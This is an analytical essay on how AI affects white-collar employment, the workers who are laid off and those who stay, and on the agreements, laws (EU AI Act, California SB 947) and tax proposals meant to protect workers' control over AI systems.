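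A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds retraining, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

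AI probably explains only part of the gap. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes, and any such estimate depends on how long the old trend would have lasted. Goldman estimated that AI removed 11,000 jobs in June 2026. Even if AI had removed that many every month since April 2023, the total would be less than a third of 1.5 million. RAISE US was founded to help workers whom AI displaces, so it has an interest in the problem. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, as Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

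The report's figures on entry-level work fit the Stanford results better. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries where AI is widespread was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the entry-level share hardly changed.

AI may also be affecting pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found that real wages had grown more slowly since 2023 in occupations where people use Claude most, especially low-paid ones, with no detectable effect on employment. The Stanford economists found changes in employment but little change in pay. The wage results are hard to reconcile, but the employment results can both be right, because a loss of junior jobs may not show up in an occupation's total if older workers keep theirs.

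### Workers and firms that report gains

One poll suggests that more workers have benefited from AI in their careers than have lost jobs to it. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned the poll of 1,250 employed American adults in July and August 2026, and describes it in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had gained a promotion or advancement that they connected with it.

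The poll left out people who were still unemployed, the group most likely to have lost a job to AI, yet its 3% figure is surprisingly large. The United States has more than 160 million employed people, so if the sample is representative, nearly five million of them have lost a job to AI, more than twenty times Goldman's count. Goldman's count misses many losses, but a gap this large suggests that some respondents wrongly blamed AI or ticked the wrong box. In a survey about a rare event, a few careless answers can account for much of the result. The promotion figures have a similar problem, because people were reporting what they believed had helped them.

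Firms' spending records provide better evidence. The 10% employment growth that SIEPR reported comes from a study by Kharazian and colleagues. They matched payments made through Ramp, a business expense company, to employment histories from online professional profiles for 21,559 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. They then grouped adopters by spending per employee and compared each firm with others in its group that adopted later.

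In the two years after adoption, the third of adopters that spent the most per employee had 10.2% more staff than the comparison firms, and 12% more entry-level staff. The other adopters had 0.6% fewer staff, a difference that could be due to chance. Entry-level workers' share of the workforce rose by 1.1 percentage points in the high-spending group and fell by 0.5 points in the low-spending group.

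The high-spending firms were small, averaging 27 employees, and spent about $34 per employee each month, or roughly $900 for a firm of that size. The low-spending firms averaged 193 employees. Together, the 1,664 high spenders had about 44,000 employees before they adopted AI, so 10% growth would mean about 4,500 jobs. The 3,969 low spenders had about 768,000 employees, and the margin of error for their result runs from a loss of about 28,000 jobs to a gain of nearly 20,000. The study shows that some small firms hired people while using AI intensively, but it cannot show that adoption added jobs across the whole sample.

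AI also may not have caused the growth. The high spenders were already growing quickly, and in three of the eleven months tested before adoption, they differed from their comparison group by more than chance would explain. New funding could explain both the AI spending and the hiring, since a company that has just raised money may buy AI tools and recruit staff at the same time.

A study of larger firms, described by MIT Sloan, offers an explanation for this kind of growth. It found that companies using AI grew faster, which helped sustain employment even in the jobs most exposed to it. Goldman, by contrast, finds weaker job growth in the non-manufacturing sectors that use AI most. Both findings can be true if the growing firms take customers from shrinking rivals. Workers who lost their jobs at those rivals would have lost them to AI, even if their employer had never used it.

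### What happened after four announcements

Evidence from individual companies can sometimes show whether AI did the work that employers said it would, which national figures cannot. In the clearest case, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union challenged the decision at the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

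In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It conceded that it had not considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant. The employees could keep their jobs, move to another role in the bank or leave. The bot may well have handled the calls the bank said it did, but the bank was wrong to judge how many people it needed from those calls when others were still coming in.

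In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, compared with eleven before. Klarna had largely stopped hiring, and its workforce was shrinking as people left. Many of its customer service agents worked for outside contractors, so a fall in their numbers would not have appeared in Klarna's own headcount.

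In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept its AI assistant, which it later said was doing the work of more than 850 agents, although some commentators treated the new hiring as proof that the AI had failed. The new jobs also differed from the old ones, because Klarna was testing a flexible arrangement for remote workers that Siemiatkowski compared to Uber. Renewed hiring therefore shows that a company needs people, but not necessarily that it is restoring the old jobs.

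Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said on a podcast in 2025 that AI agents had allowed him to reduce the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. News reports often described this as 4,000 layoffs, but the figure also includes unfilled vacancies and transfers. Salesforce explained that its agents had reduced the number of support cases, that it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of people into areas such as sales.

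The agents handled around half of customer conversations, according to Benioff. But Salesforce sells the same product, Agentforce, to other companies, so its job cuts also served as an advertisement. In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives had lost some confidence in language models and were adding fixed rules to make Agentforce more predictable. This change to the product is not evidence that Salesforce rebuilt its support team.

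Block made the boldest claim and is the hardest case to judge. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports that Jack Dorsey used AI to justify laying off 40% of the payments company's staff in February 2026. Overhiring during the pandemic is an obvious rival explanation. Block grew from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to about 13,000 four years later, so even after the cut it was larger than before the pandemic. There is no good evidence on how much of the departed employees' work AI took over or how many of them Block rehired.

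In the three cases with a known outcome, AI did part of the work. The bigger difference between the cases was who could test the employer's claims. The union at the Australian bank knew how busy the phones were and could go to a tribunal, and it won within weeks. Klarna changed course only when its chief executive decided that quality had fallen too far.

### People who leave

A layoff takes away a person's income and their choice of when to leave. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers aged 35 and over have suffered most from AI-related layoffs, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. For someone who earned $900 a week, five more weeks without work means $4,500 in lost wages, before any benefits. AI may therefore affect generations differently, keeping younger people from getting a first job and making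 it harder for older people to replace the one they had.

Earlier layoffs suggest that workers lose much more from lower pay in their later jobs than from the time they spend looking for work. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with the same employer. Over the next twenty years, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. If employers delay AI layoffs until the next recession, as Briggs's research suggests they might, each layoff could cost the worker twice as much.

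People laid off because of AI could do better or worse than these men. A factory worker whose plant closes can sometimes do the same job at another plant. A claims clerk replaced by software may struggle to do that, because other insurers can probably buy the same software. But office workers may find it easier to move between industries. AI-attributed layoffs are too recent for anyone to have measured losses over ten or twenty years.

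A long search also reduces people's control over their next job. Someone whose benefits are about to end may have to work for an employer that times every call, even though a person with savings and two offers could turn it down. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, argues for keeping employment high instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown quote him as saying that workers in a tight job market are more likely to have several offers and can demand better conditions. His argument also applies to people who still have a job, because they cannot credibly threaten to leave if other firms have stopped hiring. A hiring freeze across an industry therefore weakens their bargaining power even if nobody around them is dismissed.

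### People who stay

The effect on the remaining employees depends on how much of their former colleagues' work AI can do. Suppose ten clerks each settle 40 claims a day, and their employer dismisses four because it expects software to settle their 160 claims. If the software settles only 100, the remaining six clerks have to settle the other 300, or 50 each. That is a quarter more than before, and they may also have to check the software's decisions.

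In *Factors underlying the effect of organisational downsizing on health of employees* (2000), Mika Kivimäki and colleagues followed 764 municipal employees in Finland who kept their jobs through cuts in the 1990s. Employees took more than twice as much medically certified sick leave after major cuts as after minor ones. Changes in the work itself, including heavier physical demands, less control over the job and greater insecurity, accounted for about half the difference. These cuts were unrelated to AI, but they show that job cuts can leave the remaining employees with less control over their work.

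Some employees who keep their jobs also leave. Charlie Trevor and Anthony Nyberg found in *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs* (2008) that more employees resigned after companies downsized. Those with the best prospects elsewhere can leave most easily, and they may also be the best at spotting the software's mistakes. Others work harder for a time. In a 1992 study of a retail chain, Joel Brockner and colleagues found that employees who survived layoffs worked hardest when they felt moderately insecure, and less hard when they felt either safe or very threatened. If output rises just after a cut, a manager may therefore credit AI with work done by employees worried about their jobs.

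Direct evidence on AI and workload is thin. Wilkins cites a report by ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring work. The report found that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. But busy people may be more likely to use AI, and the figure does not separate workplaces that cut staff from those that did not.

Even less is known about whether AI-attributed cuts make people less willing to object. An employee who reports that the new system is failing risks seeming hostile to it just before the next round of layoffs. But each failure that staff report also gives the employer a reason to keep them. Because the whole team shares that benefit and only the person who speaks up takes the risk, each employee may wait for someone else to do it. Studies of earlier layoffs cannot show which motive is stronger, because the survivors were not supervising the technology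 their employer had given as the reason for the cuts. At Commonwealth Bank, the union objected on its members' behalf, so no employee had to take that risk alone.

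## Which designs, agreements and laws protect workers' control

The union at Commonwealth Bank won back 45 jobs, but workers who keep their jobs don't necessarily make the decisions in them. The employer normally determines who makes those decisions when it writes the rules for working with AI. Unions and governments can limit which rules employers set, and taxes can change which ones are profitable.

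### The right to overrule AI

In *From Automation to Augmentation*, the economist Cristian Espinal Maya proposes a questionnaire to measure how an employer has divided decisions between people and AI. It covers whether front-line staff can act on the AI's recommendations themselves, whether the output goes to them or to their supervisor, how the firm settles disagreements between a worker and the AI, and whether workers help decide which tasks the AI does.

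Espinal Maya also models when it pays to design work around people. He divides a workforce's mental skills into those that AI can make more productive, *A*, and routine ones, *C*. Designing work around people maximises profit if the first kind makes up a large enough share of the total:

*A*/(*A* + *C*) > *θ*

When workers' skills are below the threshold *θ*, the firm earns more by designing work around the machine. It can also get stuck with that design, because its staff learn little and may never gain the skills that would make a different one more profitable. Espinal Maya does not estimate the threshold for real firms. His model also assumes that better design makes people more productive with AI, so it cannot be used as evidence for that claim.

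That evidence is thin, because only 14 of the 120 studies he reviewed dealt with decision authority, while 87 dealt with workers' psychological wellbeing. Among the 6,799 Colombian manufacturers in his own data from 2019 and 2020, better-managed firms tended to innovate more, but management quality is a poor measure of whether workers have the right to overrule a machine.

An older study of factory automation is a better test. In *Advanced Manufacturing Technology, Work Design, and Performance*, Toby Wall and colleagues (1990) compared operators' work before and after their employer let them deal with faults in computer-controlled machines instead of leaving these to specialists. After the change, machines that often went wrong stood idle for less time, but there was little difference for reliable ones. The operators also enjoyed their work more and felt under less pressure. If the same holds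 for AI, giving workers authority over its output will raise performance most where the system often fails in ways they can diagnose. As AI becomes more reliable, the case for that authority will depend increasingly on its benefits to workers.

Letting people adjust a model's output, even slightly, can make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) paid people to forecast students' test results and let them choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each one by up to ten points. In another experiment, people were almost as willing to choose the model when the limit was two points as when it was ten. An employer could therefore persuade staff to use a model,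 whether good or bad, by giving them very little control over it.

### Time to check and practice without AI

People check AI more carefully if they have to think before they see its answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. This group accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants also liked these designs least, so an employer that chooses software by staff preference may pick the version that weakens workers' judgement.

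Practice matters most for the parts of a job that involve thinking. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. This suggests that office workers would keep more of their skill by regularly working out for themselves what a case requires than by occasionally spending an afternoon typing without AI.

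An employer can check an AI's work in a way that also keeps workers in practice. The rushed claims clerk had 240 files a day and time to settle only 48 properly. The insurer could choose 48 at random for the clerk to settle without seeing the AI's answer, and leave the other 192 to the AI. If the AI gets 1% of files wrong, the clerk will catch about ten errors in a month of 20 working days, and the insurer will learn which claims the AI gets wrong. But about 38 errors a month will go unchecked, so customers will need an easy way to appeal to a person who can change the decision.

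### A share of the saved time

Without a prior agreement, time saved by AI tends to turn into more work. *The automation trap* (De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer, 2026) reports on a survey of about 80,000 workers in eight countries by the jobs website Indeed. Workers most often spent the saved time on more of the same tasks. Other tasks and projects came second, and better work-life balance came third.

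*Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations that committed in advance to a six-month trial of a four-day week, with shorter hours and no cut in pay. Before the trials began, the organisations looked for ways to work more efficiently, such as dropping unnecessary meetings. Employees then reported less burnout and more job satisfaction, while those at 12 companies that kept their usual hours reported no similar change.

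The organisations had volunteered, so they were probably the ones best able to spare the time, and the savings did not come from AI. But the employers promised the shorter week before they found the savings, so managers could not quietly raise targets to absorb them.

### What staff think AI is for

Most of these measures cost the employer money now in return for benefits that may come later. In the Harvard Business Review article *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win*, De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer argue that firms that use AI to cut staff will do better at first, because the savings are immediate, but that firms that invest in their employees will overtake them. They think employees who expect AI to replace them will use it half-heartedly, and the best of them will leave.

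De Neve and colleagues have data only on what employees believe about their company's use of AI. In January 2026, BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, surveyed 1,294 people. In retail and in professional services, half of employees thought their company was using AI to eliminate their jobs rather than to empower them. The rest of the argument is a projection, drawn as two curves. The automation curve rises early and then declines through six phases, from shallow adoption to a collapse in the supply of future leaders. The augmentation curve dips and then climbs. The vertical axis has no numbers, and the survey did not follow any company from one phase to the next.

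BetterUp, which published the underlying report and employs Niederhoffer, would gain if more companies invested in developing their staff. De Neve is an economist at Oxford, and Hancock is a communication researcher at Stanford.

Evidence supports some links in the chain. Trevor and Nyberg found that more people resign after layoffs. In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (2024), Clément Bellet, De Neve and George Ward studied sales staff at British Telecom's call centres. They used local weather to separate the effect of mood on sales from the effect of sales on mood, and found that happier staff sold more. But a week of gloomy weather is very different from a year of expecting redundancy, and fear can also make people work harder for a time.

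The examples are weaker. *The automation trap* praises Microsoft under Satya Nadella for investing in new skills "instead of cutting jobs", but Microsoft announced up to 18,000 job cuts in his first year as chief executive and about 15,000 in 2025. It also credits the insurance broker Aon with cutting executives' pay to fund a pledge of no redundancies during the pandemic. Aon asked most of its other employees to take a temporary pay cut too, and later repaid them.

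De Neve and colleagues also warn that companies cannot successfully combine cutting labour costs with strengthening workers, because employees will not trust a company that invests in them while treating them as disposable. They do not compare companies to support this, and many large employers do both. A bigger problem is that their mechanism depends on employees being able to leave. An industry-wide hiring freeze makes leaving harder just when employees most need their employer to worry about losing them. A company's long-term interest may still favour strengthening workers, but workers would be unwise to rely on that without some power of their own.

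### Works councils and seats on the board

A works council can give employees some control over a system before it is introduced. In Germany, an employer needs its works council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, to introduce technology that can monitor staff. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, found that workplaces with a council had less digital technology than similar ones without. The pattern reversed where many employees did physically demanding work. This may be because employees resisted technology used mainly to monitor them but welcomed machines that reduced physical strain.

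*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023), by Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini, found a more positive relationship. Among more than 20,000 workplaces across Europe, those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and software that analyses data. Both studies compare workplaces that may differ in other ways. Together they give little evidence that representation simply blocks technology, but neither measured whether workers kept control of more decisions after the technology arrived.

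Giving workers seats on the board seems to change less than supporters or opponents expect. Germany stopped requiring certain companies founded after August 1994 to give workers a third of supervisory board seats, but kept the requirement for slightly older companies. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) compared the two groups in *Labor in the Boardroom*. Worker directors did not raise wages, and if anything, companies that had them invested slightly more in equipment and buildings.

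In 1991, Finland gave employees at larger firms a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) found that this slightly raised productivity, had at most small benefits for job quality and did not reduce resignations. Interviews suggested that representatives mainly passed information between staff and managers. Sharing information can help when both sides want the same thing, as in the laboratory experiment in which workers and managers agreed on designs for new technology, but it does little for workers whose employer has heard their objections and decided to go ahead.

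### What Hollywood's writers won

American film and television writers won enforceable limits on AI by striking for 148 days in 2023. The agreement between their union, the Writers Guild of America, and the studios ran until May 2026. Under it, a studio could not require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wanted to use it needed the studio's consent. The studio had to tell writers if any material it gave them was AI-generated.

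The agreement's most important term said that AI-generated text did not count as literary or source material, so it could not reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios pay less for rewriting an existing script than for writing an original one. Without this term, a studio could have had AI generate a rough draft and hired a writer to "rewrite" it. If an original script paid $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000, the writer would have earned $60,000 less for what might have been nearly the same work.

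These terms protected decisions and pay within a writing job, but they could not make studios commission more programmes. By the union's count, television writing jobs fell by 42% to 1,819 in the 2023–24 season, as the strike halted production and studios cut back after years of heavy spending on streaming. The agreement set minimum numbers of writers for many series, but this does not replace the jobs lost when studios make fewer series. The disclosure rule is also hard to enforce, because a writer who receives a draft may be unable to tell whether AI wrote it.

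The two sides left open whether studios could use scripts to train AI, and the union reserved the right to object. In December 2024 the union urged the studios to sue technology companies after reports that training data included dialogue from tens of thousands of films and television episodes. The studios own most of the copyrights, so the writers depended on their employers to defend the work.

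The writers had leverage because no studio could replace them with AI in 2023. Other unions have used similar leverage to prepare for replacement. That same year, hotel workers in Las Vegas won agreements that included training, advance notice of new technology and severance of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminated their job. A worker with ten years' service would receive $20,000. If that worker earned $45,000 a year and suffered the losses that Davis and von Wachter found for men laid off when unemployment was low, they would lose about $63,000 over their lifetime.

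### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to hire, evaluate or dismiss people. Under *Article 26*, published online by the European Commission, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system's design must let those people disregard, override or reverse its output, according to the text of the Act published by activeMind.legal.

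This is close to the real authority that the rushed claims clerk lacked, but the employer still decides how to organise the oversight. The Act does not set how long a reviewer has for each case or who the reviewer should be. For example, credit decisions about individuals are also high-risk, but a bank could let only a few specialists at head office override its software. The loan officer in the branch would still have to explain refusals without being able to change them.

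The duty to inform workers does not give them a veto. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92*, employers must still follow other European and national rules on consulting staff, so a German works council keeps its stronger rights. Workers in a country with weak consultation rules gain little more than the right to be informed.

Employers do not yet have to comply with most of this. The law firm Cooley explains that the duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them for employment systems until 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already in use by then will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

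A call centre that installs scoring software in 2027 may therefore be exempt from rules that would apply to a competitor that installs it a year later. How long the exemption lasts will depend on whether regulators treat frequent software updates as significant changes. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but the same law now requires them only to support its development. The ban on using AI to infer employees' emotions from their voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025 and should already prevent some of the tone analysis that call centres use.

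### Rights for people who work through apps

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further, but it covers only people who find work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts their number at about 43 million. If a platform controls someone's work, the directive presumes the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. The platform must explain how its software evaluates workers, and only a human can suspend or dismiss them. It must also consult workers' representatives before changing its systems, and give workers a private channel to talk and organise.

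Workers can contest significant automated decisions and have a human review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Human review matters because automated dismissals are often wrong. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing.

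Under the directive, the platform still decides how to set pay and share out work, provided it explains and consults. A reviewer with hundreds of appeals to clear could also end up signing off decisions in a rush. The directive does not cover the crew member whose employer's software kept assigning the same person to the bar, because a restaurant chain is not a labour platform.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*): Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Elsewhere, workers must mostly rely on older laws, which can still be powerful. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's software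 had unlawfully penalised riders who missed shifts, even when they were ill or on strike. But Simet and Bacciarelli object that workers should not have to secure their rights through individual lawsuits.

### State laws in the United States

California has passed the most direct American restrictions on dismissal by software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a wider bill in October 2025, calling its rules overly broad (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill, SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information.

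Employees can also find out whether AI played a part and ask to see the data behind the decision, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). Requiring corroboration protects workers more than merely requiring a signature. But the employer initially judges whether it relied "primarily" on the software, and it still controls the targets and schedules that can lead to a poor score. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and the risk of penalties.

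A companion law, SB 951, applies when AI or automation wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff. It requires employers to include information about AI in the advance notice they must already give. This could improve on counts of AI-related job losses based on press releases, but employers may not admit the cause. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and nearly a year later none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices had answered yes. A company that only stops hiring does not have to send a notice.

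Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required organisations to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law that drops this duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The new law will require transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review from January 2027, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. The law can cover tools used in hiring, promotion, pay and performance management, so the law firm Proskauer advises employers to start identifying which of their tools it affects.

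These laws all restrict how employers use software to judge people, but none stops an employer from dismissing people because software can do their work.

### Taxing automation

An automation tax is meant to change that decision. In the layoff-trap model, a tax on each automated task would charge firms for the customer spending that their job cuts cost other firms. The right rate is:

*τ* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)

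*ℓ* is the spending the sector loses for each displaced worker, and *N* is the number of firms. In the earlier example, *ℓ* was $35, so the tax would be $17.50 with two firms and almost $35 with very many. In each case, the tax would reduce automation to the 35% of tasks that the firms would have chosen jointly. An ordinary profit tax would not, because it takes the same share of profit whether or not a firm automates.

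Sharing profits with workers would also do little to reduce automation. If the two firms each gave workers a fifth of their profits, they would automate 51.6% of tasks instead of 52.5%. Workers would spend some of the money in the sector, but half of the spending each firm funded this way would still go to its rival.

The tax is much harder to apply outside the model. If an insurer gives its clerks an assistant that halves the time each file takes, and then replaces nobody who resigns, it is unclear whether the insurer has automated half of every task, half of the jobs or nothing. A new insurer that never employed clerks has no displaced workers to count. If it paid no tax, it could undercut the older company, whose clerks would lose their jobs anyway. A tax office could use payroll and software records to estimate automation, but firms would quickly learn to describe their software as assisting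 workers.

The tax could also slow productivity growth. If AI saves $30 on a task and the displaced clerk soon finds an equally good job, automation makes the economy richer, but a $35 tax would stop the firm from automating. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka (2021) found in *Robots and Firms* that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised their output by 20% to 25% within four years and created jobs, while firms that did not adopt them lost jobs. A country that taxed adoption might therefore have more firms that lose jobs.

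Supporters can reply that the tax could be temporary. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2022) conclude that a government should tax robots while people who trained for routine work are still in the labour market, and stop once those workers have retired. That makes sense if younger people can choose occupations that machines will not soon take over. Choosing one is harder when AI's abilities change within a year.

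### Taxing workers and machines alike

Acemoglu and colleagues prefer to tax firms at the same rate for hiring and training people as for buying equipment and software. This avoids having to define an automated task. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5% but equipment and software at about 5%. In their model, a full set of optimal taxes would raise employment by about 4%.

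Raising the tax on software to equalise rates would also make helpful tools more expensive, because the AMT Assistant is software just as the Automator is. A government could cut payroll taxes instead, but it would then have to replace the revenue, much of which pays for pensions and health care.

There is also good evidence that cheaper equipment does not always reduce employment. Mark Curtis, Daniel Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, studied a tax break that let American manufacturers deduct the cost of equipment sooner. Plants that gained more from the tax break invested more and employed more people, though wages did not rise. The machines seem to have needed operators. AI agents may need far fewer, so the finding does not settle how firms would respond to a tax on AI agents, but it is a reason not to assume that every tax break for capital subsidises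 replacing people.

### Rights over recorded expertise

Neither tax would give Meta's employees any claim on the recordings of their work. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that few people would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them, yet employees do much the same when a company trains AI on their performance. They want the law to support workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative output, but do not specify exactly what a worker would own.

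Such a right would be easiest to apply where the copied person is recognisable. Hollywood actors won an agreement in 2023 that requires studios to obtain their consent, and in many cases pay them, before using their digital replicas. A customer service model, by contrast, learns from thousands of people. If a company split $2 million a year equally among the 5,000 agents whose records it used, each would receive $400 a year, which is poor compensation for losing a job. Equal shares would also underpay the best agents, whose answers taught the model most.

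Employers already own most of what their staff produce at work, and could make new recruits sign away their right over the recordings as a condition of the job. Making that right impossible to waive would prevent this. But if each worker could refuse the use of their recordings, novices might lose the kind of assistant that made inexperienced call-centre agents much more productive. Collective bargaining is a better fit because a union could trade the use of the recordings for something worth more than $400, such as guaranteed retraining.

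### Governments as customers

Governments can also influence which tools developers build through what they buy. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest starting with health care and education, where the public sector pays much of the cost. In 2023, government insurance programmes covered 43% of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care. These programmes could pay for the additional care that nurse practitioners can provide with AI, if licensing rules also let them provide it. Buyers can judge a tool by what it lets staff do, without having to define automation for the whole economy.

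Public money can change what organisations install. After a 2009 law introduced incentives for American hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalties for those that did not, the share that had them rose from about 10% to nearly all within a decade. But Christine Sinsky and colleagues, who observed doctors for *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), found that doctors spent nearly two hours on record-keeping and desk work for every hour with patients. A government that wants AI to help nurses or teachers would have to measure how it changes their working day, as well as how many hospitals and schools have bought it.
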